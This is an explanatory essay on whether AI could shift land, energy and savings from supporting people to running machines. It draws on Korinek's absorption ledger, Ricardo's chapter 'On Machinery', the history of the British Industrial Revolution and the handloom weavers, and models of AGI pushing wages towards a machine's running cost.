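# Would Resources Shift from Supporting People to Running Machines as AI Grows?

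## What it means to spend resources on people or on machines

An economy can use many of the same resources either to support people or to run machines. A field can grow wheat for bread or hold solar panels for a data centre. A gas plant can heat homes or power servers. A household's savings for the year can pay for a child's schooling or, through a bank or stock exchange, buy a warehouse robot. For most of history, machines needed people to work them, and whoever wanted a machine's output usually had to support its worker. Artificial intelligence (AI) that does the work by itself would make production depend less on supporting people. The question is whether food, housing, care and schooling would still reach people or whether land, power and savings would shift to machine-run production, and whether such a shift would leave anyone without enough.

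People get resources in four ways. They earn wages. They draw income from things they own, such as houses, farmland or shares. They receive transfers, which are payments or services without work in return, such as a pension or a place at a public school. And they depend on family or charity, as every small child does. In *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2024), the economist Anton Korinek describes labour as the main source of income for most people. AI threatens wages directly because it competes with people for work. It would affect the other three sources indirectly, because governments raise much of their revenue from pay, workers buy their houses out of pay, and parents mostly support their children out of pay. Still, people can live on the other sources without a wage, as a retired teacher with a pension and a paid-off flat does.

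### The vocabulary

Maintenance costs are the resources needed to keep a person alive or a machine running for a given period. In a bakery, the baker needs food, clothes and a home, and the oven needs gas, repairs and eventual replacement. Marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of an input. If one more baker would add eighty loaves a day, those loaves are the baker's marginal product. In a competitive market, their value sets the baker's pay, because an owner who paid more would lose money on the hire, and one who paid much less would lose the baker to another bakery.

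Ovens are a reproducible factor, an input that people can make more of by investing. The busy street corner is a fixed factor, because nobody can build another one. Its landlord collects what economists call rent, which is income from owning something scarce, beyond what is needed to keep it in use. The labour share is the part of national income paid to people for their work, rather than to the owners of ovens and corners.

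Which of these inputs is scarce matters a great deal. In Korinek's account, land was the bottleneck before the Industrial Revolution. The population could grow until the land could feed no more people, so an extra worker was worth little. Then factories and machines multiplied, workers became the scarce input, and living standards in advanced economies rose about twentyfold. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the economically valuable work that people do, would make the worker's contribution reproducible too. Korinek thinks that computers, robots and human labour may then become cheaper relative to other things, while energy, food and housing may become more expensive, which would hurt anyone who sells labour and buys food.

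### Smaller shares and smaller amounts

People can lose out in relative or absolute terms. In a relative decline, they receive a smaller share of total resources, though the amount they receive may grow. In an absolute decline, they receive fewer resources than before, and in the extreme case too few to live on.

The amount people receive is their share of the economy's output multiplied by the size of that output. If their share halves while the economy doubles, they receive the same amount as before. Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled scenarios in which AGI arrives within 5 or 20 years, output grows more than tenfold and wages collapse. In an economy ten times the size, people's share could fall from today's two thirds to 7% without making them poorer on average. But that 7% would have to reach them through something other than wages. In the same scenario, a person with nothing to sell except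 labour, and no pension or family to fall back on, would become much poorer in absolute terms.

Changes in households' share of the economy can mislead about whether people are better off. US household consumption rose from 74% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a period) in 1929 to 81.8% in 1932, according to *Shares of gross domestic product* (2025) from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts. Households were much poorer after these years, the worst of the Depression, but their share rose because investment had collapsed. During the Second World War, their share fell from 71.9% in 1939 to under 54% in 1942. For households to consume as much as before, the economy had to grow by roughly a third in those three years, and it grew by more than that.

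### Korinek's ledger

Standard economics counts what people use as consumption and what machines use as investment, which makes it awkward to ask how people and machines currently divide the economy. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, proposed treating both uses alike, as the first step towards a model of people and machines as rival populations. He used the term "absorption" for all resources used to maintain, improve or multiply people or machines. For a person, absorption includes lunch, a nursing course and the cost of raising a child. For a server, it includes a replacement fan, a better chip and the addition of a second server.

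A year later, Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, applied the idea to US spending in the second quarter of 2018. He counted household consumption as human absorption, at an annual rate of $13.9 trillion, or 68% of GDP, and investment as machine absorption, at $3.6 trillion, or 18%. He classed government spending, at $3.5 trillion, or 17%, as shared because it buys both school meals and radar stations. Government spending here excludes pensions and other cash transfers, which count as human absorption once the recipients spend them. The three percentages add up to 103 because Americans bought more than they produced, and GDP excludes imports.

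The figures below give the same ledger for the second quarter of 2026, the latest quarter for which all three lines are available. They come from BEA's *Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026), *Gross Private Domestic Investment* (2026) and *Government Consumption Expenditures and Gross Investment* (2026). Each share is a percentage of the three lines' total, not of GDP, so the shares add up to 100.

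| | 2018, $ trillion | 2018 share | 2026, $ trillion | 2026 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human absorption (household consumption) | 13.9 | 66% | 22.0 | 66% |
| Machine absorption (private investment) | 3.6 | 17% | 5.7 | 17% |
| Shared absorption (government) | 3.5 | 17% | 5.6 | 17% |

The investment figure is an August estimate and the other two are later estimates, so a difference of a tenth of a trillion dollars would mean little. The split is the same to the nearest percentage point as it was eight years earlier, even though an AI investment boom is well under way. The yearly figures don't show a climb in between either. BEA's *Shares of gross domestic product* (2026) puts private investment at 17.9% of GDP in 2021, 18.6% in 2022 and 17.7% in 2025.

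The national accounts have no line for AI, so AI spending is hard to state in dollars. The nearest category is information processing equipment. Spending on it rose at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 9.6% for software, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). AI is only part of all business investment apart from housing, so that total is an upper limit. It was 13.9% of GDP at the end of 2025, up from 13.6% a year earlier, according to BEA.

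Over the same year, total private investment barely moved, from 17.6% of GDP to 17.5%, while the remainder, home building plus changes in firms' stocks of unsold goods, fell from 4.0% to 3.6%. Machine absorption oddly includes home building, which made up 3.7% of GDP in the second quarter of 2026, according to the National Association of Home Builders' *Housing’s Share of GDP Moves Lower in the Second Quarter* (2026). That is about a fifth of all machine absorption. When builders put up fewer houses and more data centres, resources move from people to machines, but Korinek's totals do not change. The movement so far is small, and the news report attributes the weakness in housing to high mortgage rates, without mentioning data centres outbidding home buyers.

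### Why the machine line is hard to read

Korinek himself warned that the ledger severely under-measures machine absorption. The accounts are designed to count only final goods, so they leave out what firms use up along the way. A family's electricity bill counts as consumption, but a data centre's is a business expense, which enters GDP only as part of the price of whatever the data centre helps to sell. If the buyer is a household, that electricity is counted as human absorption. The ledger therefore includes people's daily upkeep but misses most of what it takes to run a machine from day to day.

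Most of the investment line covers wear and tear. Gross private investment ran at about $5.6 trillion a year in the first quarter of 2026, but net investment, the part that adds to the stock of buildings and equipment, was only about $1.2 trillion, according to BEA's *Net domestic investment* (2026). Nearly four dollars in five replaced what had worn out or gone out of date.

Anyone who looks only at dollar shares could also miss a large physical build-up of machines. Korinek pointed out in 2018 that the goods people absorb take more human labour to produce than the goods machines absorb, so the machines' goods get cheaper faster. A constant 17% of spending can then buy a steadily growing quantity of machines.

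All of these faults make the machine line too low or too steady. The main weakness, which better statistics would not fix, is that investment usually serves later human consumption. A new block of flats counts as investment when it is built, but the people who live there consume housing for decades afterwards, which is why housing services make up another 12.1% of GDP on the consumption side. The bakery's oven is also investment, and it bakes bread for people. A country that raises its machine share from 17% to 25% may simply be putting off some consumption now to have more in ten years, as a family does when it saves. Investment would stop serving human consumption only if the proceeds were put into more machines indefinitely and no person ever drew on them. Whether an economy could run like that is a separate question, but a single year's accounts would look the same whether or not people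 eventually consumed the proceeds.

A falling labour share doesn't show that people as a group are getting less, though it is often cited as the measure of how much income machines are taking. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reports that workers received 54.1% of US nonfarm business output as compensation in the first quarter of 2026, the lowest share on record, down from 65% in the early 1950s. Some of the other 45.9% replaces worn-out equipment and some goes in tax. Because machines own nothing, the rest goes to people who are owners, or to funds and firms that people own. Korinek's 2018 figures on the income side likewise assigned all national income, profits as well as wages, to humans. This gave humans 84% of gross national product (GDP adjusted for income from abroad) and machines only the 16% that covered wear and tear. A falling labour share mostly records a shift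 between two of the four channels, from wages to ownership, which is bad for workers who own nothing.

### What would show that people are losing out

An absolute decline would be a fall in what people can buy, per person and after inflation, that lasts longer than the investment takes to pay off. A few rich households can keep the average up while others go without, so it would help to compare the prices of food, energy and housing with the incomes of the poorer half, and to check whether transfers or income from property made up for lost wages. Wars and droughts also make people poorer, so researchers would have to show that machines caused the loss, either because they took the work or because their owners outbid households for power and land.

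Recent American figures meet some of these tests. Hourly compensation after inflation fell at an annual rate of 3.1% in the second quarter of 2026, but only 0.1% over the full year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS, 2026). Consumer spending nonetheless grew at a 4.2% rate in the third quarter, and richer households did most of that spending, as Reuters' *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026) reports. Households saved 3.8% of their income in September, down from 4.1% in August. In KIOS's *With days to go before the midterms* (2026), a shop manager in Iowa said that she and her husband had put off repairs to their house and barely ate out.

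Spending on people is growing even though many of them feel squeezed, a difference that an average can hide. It is much harder to attribute the squeeze to machines. The same radio report attributes the rise in energy costs to the conflict with Iran, and the economist it quotes says businesses and consumers are having to cope with tariffs and the war. The report mentions AI only as a source of growth. Pay after inflation fell by a tenth of a percent in a year when war was pushing up petrol prices, which is weak evidence of an absolute decline and no evidence that AI caused one.

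## When funds that paid for workers' upkeep go into machinery

Building a machine takes food and working time now, in return for more output later. In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, the English economist David Ricardo described a case in which this happens without loss to the machine's owner, but more than half of his workers lose their living. Ricardo had told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. He withdrew that view in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of his book in 1821.

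Nobody knows exactly what changed Ricardo's mind. He had rejected a similar argument that another economist, John Barton, put to him in 1817. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, think events probably persuaded him. He entered Parliament in 1819 and joined its committee on poor relief, which heard much evidence that workers could not live on their wages. Meanwhile, cotton weavers in the north were protesting about their wages.

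### The £20,000 example

Ricardo imagined a man with £20,000 of capital who farms and also manufactures necessities. Buildings and tools make up £7,000 of his capital, and the other £13,000 is the food and other necessities he holds at the start of the year to support his workers. He pays them £13,000 in wages, and they spend all of it on these goods. By the end of the year they have produced £15,000 of new food and necessities. He keeps £13,000 of this to start the next year and lives on the remaining £2,000, a 10% profit on his capital.

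Ricardo called the £15,000 the gross produce and the £2,000 the net produce. For a whole country, net produce is profits plus landlords' rent, and workers live on the rest of the gross produce.

One year the man sets half his workers to build a machine, while the other half produce food as usual. Nobody suffers yet, because everyone is living on last year's food. At the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 of food. He takes his usual £2,000 of food for himself, which leaves £5,500 to support workers the next year.

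| | Ordinary year | Year the machine is built | Each year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food on hand to support workers | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Machine produced | – | £7,500 | – |
| Owner's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

If the old fund supported 130 men, the new one supports 55, leaving the other 75 without an employer or food. With the machine's help, the 55 produce £7,500 a year, enough to replace the fund that supports them and pay the owner his £2,000.

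The owner is as rich as before. His old buildings and tools (£7,000), the machine (£7,500) and the remaining food (£5,500) still add up to £20,000, and he still earns 10% on it. Ricardo asked why the owner should care whether the gross produce was £3,000 or £15,000, so long as his net income held up. The workers' food is a cost to him, and the machine lets him do without most of it.

This is an absolute decline in the strict sense, and it would be hard to repair by sharing. Even if the owner gave up his whole profit, £2,000 of food would not replace the missing £7,500. The missing food was never grown because the men who would have grown it spent a year making something else, and afterwards they had nothing to live on while they grew more.

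In Ricardo's example, the machine leaves the owner's profit unchanged, which gives him no obvious reason to build it. Ricardo held the profit steady to keep the arithmetic simple, and he expected that in practice the same money would buy the owner more goods. Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, worked out what other assumptions his numbers require. In their version, the economy is not growing, the profit rate stays at 10%, and the machine suits only some of the better land. The farmers who adopt it expect an extra profit, but once it is in use, landlords take the gain as higher rent. These assumptions are strong, but Freni and Salvadori argue that Ricardo needed them to isolate the effect, and that the effect itself need not be rare.

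### Food for horses

In Ricardo's other case, workers can lose their jobs even if output doesn't fall. A farmer employs a hundred men and finds that feeding fifty men's food to horses instead would give him a larger harvest, even after paying interest on the price of the horses. When he switches, his net produce rises and the gross produce may rise too, but fifty men lose their jobs.

This example is closer than the machine example to the gas plant that can heat homes or power servers, because the owner gives the food to whichever user brings him more. In Korinek's terms, food has moved from human absorption to the upkeep of working animals, which play the role of machines here.

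Ricardo thought the fifty men would never get back into farming. They might find work in manufacturing or as servants, if the harvest grew enough for the farmer to support both them and the horses. The food to support them would then exist, unlike in the machine example, but the farmer would own it and have no particular need of the men.

### Ricardo's own qualifications

Ricardo did not want anyone to conclude that the state should discourage machines. He gave several reasons to expect the damage to be smaller or shorter than in his example.

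Machines make goods cheaper, so an owner with the same money and wants can save more, and he hires people when he invests his savings. If the machine is productive enough, the net produce alone could eventually contain as much food as the gross produce once did, enough to employ everybody again. The delay matters a lot to the workers waiting for jobs. In the £20,000 example, an owner who consumed nothing and saved his entire profit would need almost four years to rebuild the lost £7,500, not counting any return on his savings.

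What the rich buy also matters. A landlord who spends his income on servants supports more people than one who spends it on furniture, because the food he buys supports the servants as well as the workers who produced it. In Freni and Salvadori's reconstruction, landlords who spend their rent on luxuries made by labour alone would restore total employment only if the machine raised their rent by 8,250 units of corn a year, more than the 7,500 the wage fund had lost.

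Ricardo's largest concession was that, in reality, inventions come gradually and people mostly build machines out of new savings. His argument had assumed that the machine arrives suddenly and that the owner pays for it out of the fund that supports his workers. If the owner uses new savings instead, that fund stays intact, and the demand for labour still grows as capital grows, only more slowly than capital does. Freni and Salvadori agree that in a growing economy the displaced workers would find work again, after some unemployment and a temporary slowdown.

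His last reason was that if a state discouraged machines, owners would take their capital abroad, where it would employ nobody at home. Capital that stayed, even as machines, would always create some demand for labour, because people had to build and run the machines. That was a safe premise in 1821, but Ricardo knew his argument depended on it. In a letter of the same year, which Acemoglu and Johnson quote, he wrote that if machinery could do all the work labour does, there would be no demand for labour. The closer machines come to that point, the less workers gain from keeping the capital at home, unless they own some of it or the state taxes it.

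### Wicksell's objection and Samuelson's reply

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell accepted that machines could hurt workers but denied that they could reduce a country's output. Boianovsky (2014) traces how Wicksell reached this view around 1900 from the principle that free competition maximises output. When a machine displaces workers, they compete for other jobs and wages fall. At the lower wage, some employer will find it worth hiring them, perhaps on a farm that still uses the old methods. Their work there adds to total output. On this view, Ricardo's 75 men would still have work, but at lower wages.

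The American economist Paul Samuelson sided with Ricardo in *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery* (1988) and again a year later in "Ricardo Was Right!". His reply depends on the number of workers, which Wicksell's argument takes as given. Ricardo, like most economists of his time, assumed that the population shrinks when wages fall below subsistence and grows when they rise above it, until wages just cover subsistence.

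Suppose that a labourer needs ten sacks of corn a year to live, and that after the machine arrives the most he can add on any farm is six. While he is there to work, Wicksell is right. Output is six sacks higher with him than without him, and his wage has fallen from ten sacks to six. But he can't live on six. In Ricardo's long run, deaths or fewer births reduce the number of labourers, and the wage of those who remain climbs back to ten. The six sacks he would have added are lost. Rent and profit are higher than before, and total output can be lower. This happens even though the market works properly throughout and nobody is involuntarily unemployed.

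Samuelson (1994) disagreed with parts of the chapter. In *La Falacia Clásica Clásica*, the Spanish text of "The Classical Classical Fallacy", he called the contrast between a fund for wages and capital tied up in machines a red herring. In his simplest counterexample, which has no capital, labour and land produce corn in fixed proportions, and somebody discovers how to grow the same corn with fewer workers. Wages can fall to zero in the short run. In the long run the population is smaller, the harvest is the same and landlords keep the difference. In other examples, producers replace machinery with raw materials and the population still shrinks. The harm comes from needing fewer people, whatever form the capital takes. Samuelson thought Ricardo's hopeful remarks about new savings and more servants sounded like wishful thinking from someone who did not want to weaken the case for free markets.

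Hansson (1983), in *Wicksell's Critique of Ricardo's Chapter “On Machinery”*, interprets the dispute as a difference between classical and neoclassical methods, which seems right. Each side answers its own question correctly. For a modern country, Wicksell's assumption is better over any period that a government plans for, since lower wages do not reduce the number of adults looking for work. If output rises while wages fall, the economy has the four sacks that the labourer is missing, and someone could transfer them to him, which nobody could do in Ricardo's £20,000 example. But Wicksell's market does not make this transfer by itself, and a labourer who never receives the sacks is in the position that Ricardo described.

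### The test in Britain

Ricardo wrote in the middle of the Industrial Revolution, so Britain is the natural place to check his argument. Friedrich Engels reported in 1845 that British industrialists were growing rich while workers stayed poor, and Allen (2009) named the period after him in *Engels’ pause*. Allen compared output per worker with the real wage, which is pay adjusted for prices.

By his figures, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage rose by only 12%. From 1800 to 1830 the real wage did not grow. The profit rate doubled, and labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth. The pattern reversed between 1840 and 1900, when output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

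Allen's explanation resembles Ricardo's point about new savings. Inventions raised the demand for capital to build mills, cities and housing. Workers on average saved nothing, so the capital had to come from capitalists and landlords, who saved about a fifth and a seventh of their incomes respectively. Income shifted towards profits, investment rose from about 6% of GDP in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s, and by mid-century there was enough capital for wages to grow along with productivity. Population growth also mattered. When Allen re-ran his model without it, the pause in wage growth disappeared, because savings no longer had to equip so many additional workers.

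Several economists think that Allen exaggerated the pause. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, recalculated Allen's 46% by Allen's own method and got 39%. With newer output data, he found that output per worker rose by 44% between 1770 and 1840 and workers' purchasing power by 27%, which leaves a much smaller gap. Other wage series show faster growth. For 1780 to 1840, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate a rise of 35%, and Gregory Clark estimates 46.5%, which would leave no gap. Allen replies that Clark's price index is poor, and that even Clark's series contains a pause.

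Crafts and Allen disagree most about labour's share. Both put it at 55.8% in 1800, but by 1840 it had fallen to 49.0% in Allen's data and risen to 59.2% in Crafts's. They differ because Allen adjusted wages for the prices of what workers bought, while Crafts adjusted them for the prices of what the country produced, which is the right comparison for dividing up national income. British industry was making ever cheaper cotton goods and exporting many of them, so the prices of what workers made fell relative to the prices of what they bought. Workers could therefore keep their share of output yet be able to buy little more with it. In Crafts's figures, the new industrialists' profits grew at the expense of landlords' rents.

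Crafts's result suggests that a steady labour share would be little reassurance if AI changes prices as Korinek expects, because cheap computing can't replace food any more than cheap cloth can.

The average worker does not end up with less in any of these series, and Ricardo's fund for workers did not shrink for the country as a whole. According to Crafts, population grew by 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820, or roughly 75% in total, while real earnings rose by 11.6%. If the number of workers grew in line with population, the total going to their support almost doubled in those fifty years. Crafts calculates that in earlier centuries such population growth would have cut wages by about a quarter. At worst, British workers in these decades experienced a relative decline, and its size is disputed.

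The British case is also a weak test of what fast automation would do, because most British workers did not work with the new machines. As late as 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making accounted for 13.4% of employment, and before 1830 steam power added about 0.02 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker. Crafts advises economists who want a historical example of rapid labour-saving change to look elsewhere.

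### The handloom weavers

National averages hide what happened in cotton, the one industry where machines did arrive quickly. Cotton is spun into yarn and then woven into cloth, and inventors mechanised spinning first. In the early eighteenth century, spinning a hundred pounds of cotton by hand took over 50,000 hours. By about 1795, machines had cut that to 300. Yarn became cheap and plentiful, and more weavers were needed to turn it into cloth. In *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, Allen (2017) counts about 37,000 handloom weavers in 1780 and 240,000 in 1820. Their pay rose from 75 old pence a week in 1770 to 276 in 1805 (there were 240 to the pound).

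Economists of the time found this reassuring, believing that weaving had absorbed the people displaced when machines took over spinning. Acemoglu and Johnson think Ricardo's early optimism came from that experience. But these early economists overlooked many women. Hand spinning had employed up to 20% of women and children by about 1770, according to *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution*, and much of this work was in places with no cotton boom to replace it. In *A historical episode of job destroying technology*, Schneider (2026) examined replies from 1,563 parishes to an official survey of the early 1830s. Women had little or irregular work in 34% of the parishes and none in another 14%. Some parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked about it.

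Power looms then replaced handloom weavers, increasing their share of British cotton cloth production from about 5% around 1815 to 95% around 1845. By the mid-1820s, a boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much cloth as a weaver at home. A handloom weaver's weekly earnings fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830, and prices did not fall enough to make up for this. Based on figures that witnesses gave a parliamentary committee in 1835, a weaver's weekly income could buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 but only 103 pounds around 1820, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. Weavers became poorer in absolute terms while the industry's output grew rapidly.

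The timing suggests that machines were not the only cause. Average pay across the cotton industry had already fallen by a quarter between 1806 and 1815, when hardly anyone used a power loom. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to start, and people kept entering the trade long after its best years. Overcrowding probably caused much of the early fall in pay, and the power loom then kept pay from recovering.

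Factory owners built power looms and sold cheaper cloth, which drove down what an hour at a handloom was worth. Unlike the employer in Ricardo's example, the weavers' employers did not divert the money for workers' keep by taking men off weaving for a year to build machines. Falling wages can ruin a worker as badly as a diverted fund can, but in the weavers' case the country had more food and cloth than before, so someone could have compensated them for their loss, as in Wicksell's version of the argument.

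Most weavers stayed at their handlooms for years. Some hated the idea of factory discipline, and there were few factory jobs to move to. In 1820 factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving, against 240,000 at handlooms, and they wanted women and children, who could be paid less. Crafts estimates that 43,000 handloom weavers were left in 1850. Wages across the country had started to rise by then, but too late to help a weaver who had been thirty in 1806.

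### Why wages rose later

In Allen's account, the pause ended because high profits paid for more capital, which eventually raised wages. Acemoglu and Johnson think none of this was automatic. They stress that new technologies after about 1850, above all the railways, created new kinds of work. They also point out that under 10% of men could vote before 1832 and that workers had no legal right to bargain together, so employers had little reason to share their gains. Crafts finds that new kinds of work were already spreading before 1850. Lower-middle-class families, such as those of clerks and shopkeepers, rose from 8.6% of all families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846.

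The difference matters for whether AI would follow the same path. In Allen's account, wages recovered because machines needed workers. He puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.2, which means that employers could hardly replace one with the other. A country that keeps accumulating capital then runs short of workers and has to pay them more. If machines can do the work alone, as in the modern models of self-financing automation, more capital need not make workers scarce, and high profits could keep funding new machines without raising wages. On Acemoglu and Johnson's account, the recovery would depend on new tasks that people do better than machines, and AGI, as defined earlier, would leave no such tasks of economic value.

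### From tenants to sheep

Ricardo's farmer moved food from men to horses. A landlord can do the same with land, and many people have described English enclosure that way. Enclosure turned open fields and shared commons into separate private farms, and Parliament passed thousands of acts to carry it out in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Karl Marx held that it drove workers off the land and into the factories. Allen disagrees, arguing that parliamentary enclosure did not push workers out of the countryside and that poor relief paid men to stay there.

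Enclosure could still leave people worse off without moving them. A family that had grazed a cow on the common lost a source of food that did not depend on anyone hiring them. Acemoglu and Johnson suggest that when handloom weavers' pay collapsed, they could not go back to farming partly because there was less common land.

The Highland Clearances are much closer to Ricardo's example of horses. From the late eighteenth to the mid-nineteenth century, landlords in the Scottish Highlands removed tenants from the inland valleys and let the land to sheep farmers, who could pay more for it. A few shepherds could look after ground on which whole townships had grown their food. Some families moved to small plots on the coast, where landlords wanted them to fish and gather seaweed, and others left for the Lowland towns or North America. The land earned a higher rent, so its net produce in Ricardo's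 sense rose, but it supported fewer people. Most of the tenants had short leases or none, so they had no claim on the higher rent, which went to the landlords.

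## When a person's pay no longer covers the cost of living

Ricardo thought that if machinery could do all the work, there would be no demand for labour. Most economists who have modelled AGI disagree, because somebody will usually hire a person at a low enough wage. They differ on how far pay would fall and whether anyone could live on it.

### The floor under pay

In Ricardo's long run, the wage of a labourer who needs ten sacks of corn a year recovers from six to ten because the number of labourers shrinks. A machine that did the same work for the equivalent of two sacks a year in fuel, repairs and replacement would prevent that recovery. The number of labourers may still shrink, but owners would replace them with machines. They would keep adding machines as long as one more produced over two sacks' worth, and each addition would lower the value of an extra worker's labour. Pay could fall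 as far as the machine's running cost of two sacks, even though the labourer needs ten to live.

Machines need not get any cheaper for this to start. In their literature review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023; final version 2026), Trammell and Korinek point out that wages rise in a growing economy, so if a machine that can do all work is possible at some price, wages will eventually rise enough to make it worth building.

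### Barnett's argument

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that this could happen to human labour in general. He starts from a standard formula for a country's output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land, which stands in for any fixed factor. The exponents sum to one, so doubling labour, capital and land together doubles output, while each extra unit of labour alone adds less output than the last. If AGI can do every job, each running copy counts as one more worker, and L can grow as fast as factories make computers.

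Barnett gives no values for the exponents, so this illustration uses 0.6 for labour (a), 0.3 for capital (b) and 0.1 for land (c), and assumes that AGI multiplies labour by 100. The wage equals labour's marginal product, which is proportional to L^(a−1) × K^b when land and technology stay the same. If capital is fixed, the wage falls to 100^(−0.4) of its old level, or about 16%. If capital also grows 100-fold, the wage falls to 100^(−0.1), or about 63%. The last column of the table adds land's exponent to capital's, so that no input is fixed.

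| Labour × 100 | Capital fixed | Capital × 100 | Capital × 100, no land needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | × 16 | × 63 | × 100 |
| Wage, compared with before | 16% | 63% | 100% |
| Gain in technology that restores the wage | 531% | 58% | none |

The country becomes much richer in every column, but each worker becomes poorer in two of them. A 58% gain in technology is a modest requirement, though, since growth of 2% a year would achieve it in about 23 years.

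In this example, slow-growing capital is a far greater threat to pay than scarce land is. Suppose pay starts at ten times the cost of living and technology doesn't change. Labour would have to grow about 300-fold before pay fell to the cost of living if capital were fixed, but ten-billion-fold if capital grew as fast as labour.

The supply of labour could grow quickly. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about ten million virtual researchers if software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. They also cite estimates that this capacity doubles about every ten months. At that pace, the number of virtual researchers would pass eight billion, roughly the number of people alive, in about eight years. Barnett contrasts this kind of growth with the American railway network, which would take an enormous amount of work to double.

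His case doesn't depend on railways, however. AGI would also help to build things and do research, and he thinks this could well keep wages up for many years. But he is pessimistic about the long run, because technology can't improve forever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress fades, each additional machine has less land and energy to work with, and pay falls towards what a machine costs to run. He expects that to be less than a person's cost of living, since people tire and slack off, and a machine that didn't would get more done with the same energy.

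In January 2025 he put the chance that wages would fall below subsistence at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100 years. These odds are his judgement, and they allow for laws that protect human jobs and for customers who prefer people. The argument from physical limits shows that wage growth must stop some day, but its timescale is 30,000 years, far longer than his. For wages to fall below subsistence within a century, machines would have to multiply faster than capital and technology can keep up, which he thinks is uncertain.

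### Gains from trade and a living wage

A machine that needs no workers competes with them, however an economic model classifies it. Some readers who replied to Barnett online argued that he should have counted AI as capital (K), because it is a tool that people buy, and that more capital has been raising wages since the Industrial Revolution. But a power loom can raise a worker's pay because somebody has to mind it.

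They also expected AI to take over work piecemeal. Call centres would be automated early, patients would want human doctors for a long time, and many workers would move up to managing teams of AI systems. That may well describe the years before AGI, but Barnett's argument is about machines that can also manage. A reader who took his side argued that if the land that feeds a programmer could instead be used to run machines that do her job many times over, she couldn't pay enough from her salary to keep it for food.

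The best-known objection is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. Suppose a person can check one set of accounts or answer ten letters in a day, and a machine can do a hundred of either. Checking a set of accounts means giving up ten letters for the person but only one for the machine, so the person should answer letters. Since the machine does both jobs at the same rate, a letter and a set of accounts sell for the same price. The person can therefore trade a day's letters for ten checked sets of accounts, which would have taken ten days to check alone.

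Now suppose that the machine costs £20 a day to run. Competition between machine owners brings the price of a letter down to 20p, and the person earns £2 a day. Measured in accounts, trade has multiplied what this person can get for a day's work by ten, but £2 still doesn't pay for food and a room. The principle guarantees that people gain by trading, compared with working alone, but as Barnett says, it is compatible with any wage, however low.

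### When better technology has to raise wages

*Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2017) raises a stronger objection by working out when new technology must raise the average wage. It assumes that doubling all inputs doubles output, that firms compete, and that the interest rate stays constant. If machines and other investment goods also don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods, the average worker gains. Most data suggest that investment goods have been getting cheaper. Even if they did become more expensive, at least one type of worker would still have to gain. The journal version (Caselli and Manning, 2019) is more cautious, calling it unlikely that technology would lower all workers' wages.

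They reason that better technology gets more output from the same inputs, and that the extra output goes either to workers or to owners of capital. If competition and a constant interest rate keep the return on capital unchanged, it has to go to workers.

The American social scientist Herbert Simon had published a simpler version in 1965, which Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) dug out of an old book. Simon imagined an economy with one good, whose price is 1. Competition makes the cost of producing it equal to its price:

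wage × labour per unit + (1 + interest rate) × capital per unit = 1

The numbers below are an illustration of how this works.

| Technique | Labour per unit | Capital per unit | Interest rate | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% | 0.90 |
| Saves labour | 0.4 | 0.5 | 10% | 1.13 |
| Saves capital | 0.5 | 0.4 | 10% | 1.12 |
| Replaces labour with capital | 0.2 | 0.7 | 10% | 1.15 |
| The same, with capital scarce | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18% | 0.87 |

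At a constant interest rate, any technique worth adopting raises the wage, even one that cuts the need for labour by more than half. The wage falls only in the last row, where firms want so much new capital that the interest rate jumps. Simon saw this as the only way technology could lower wages, and it could happen. In a comment on the Digitopoly article, the economist Ben Moll wrote that he and two colleagues had overturned the result by assuming that savers supply more capital only at a higher return. The Bank of England's *The Labour Market Impact* notes that workers suffer in that case because too little is invested in the new machines.

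The conclusion also fails if an input other than labour is in fixed supply. Caselli and Manning give the example of robots that need some rare earth. The owners of that rare earth might then collect all the gains. Caselli and Manning say this differs from most accounts of how technology hurts workers, but it is the argument Barnett makes. The three largely agree about the mechanism, and differ over whether anything apart from labour will be scarce enough to matter.

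### Wages that collapse before full automation

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models work as many small tasks, ranked by how much computing a machine needs to perform them. People can do every task, and machines can do those that require less than a certain amount of computing, which rises over time. Output requires all the tasks, so doing more of one can't make up for a lack of another.

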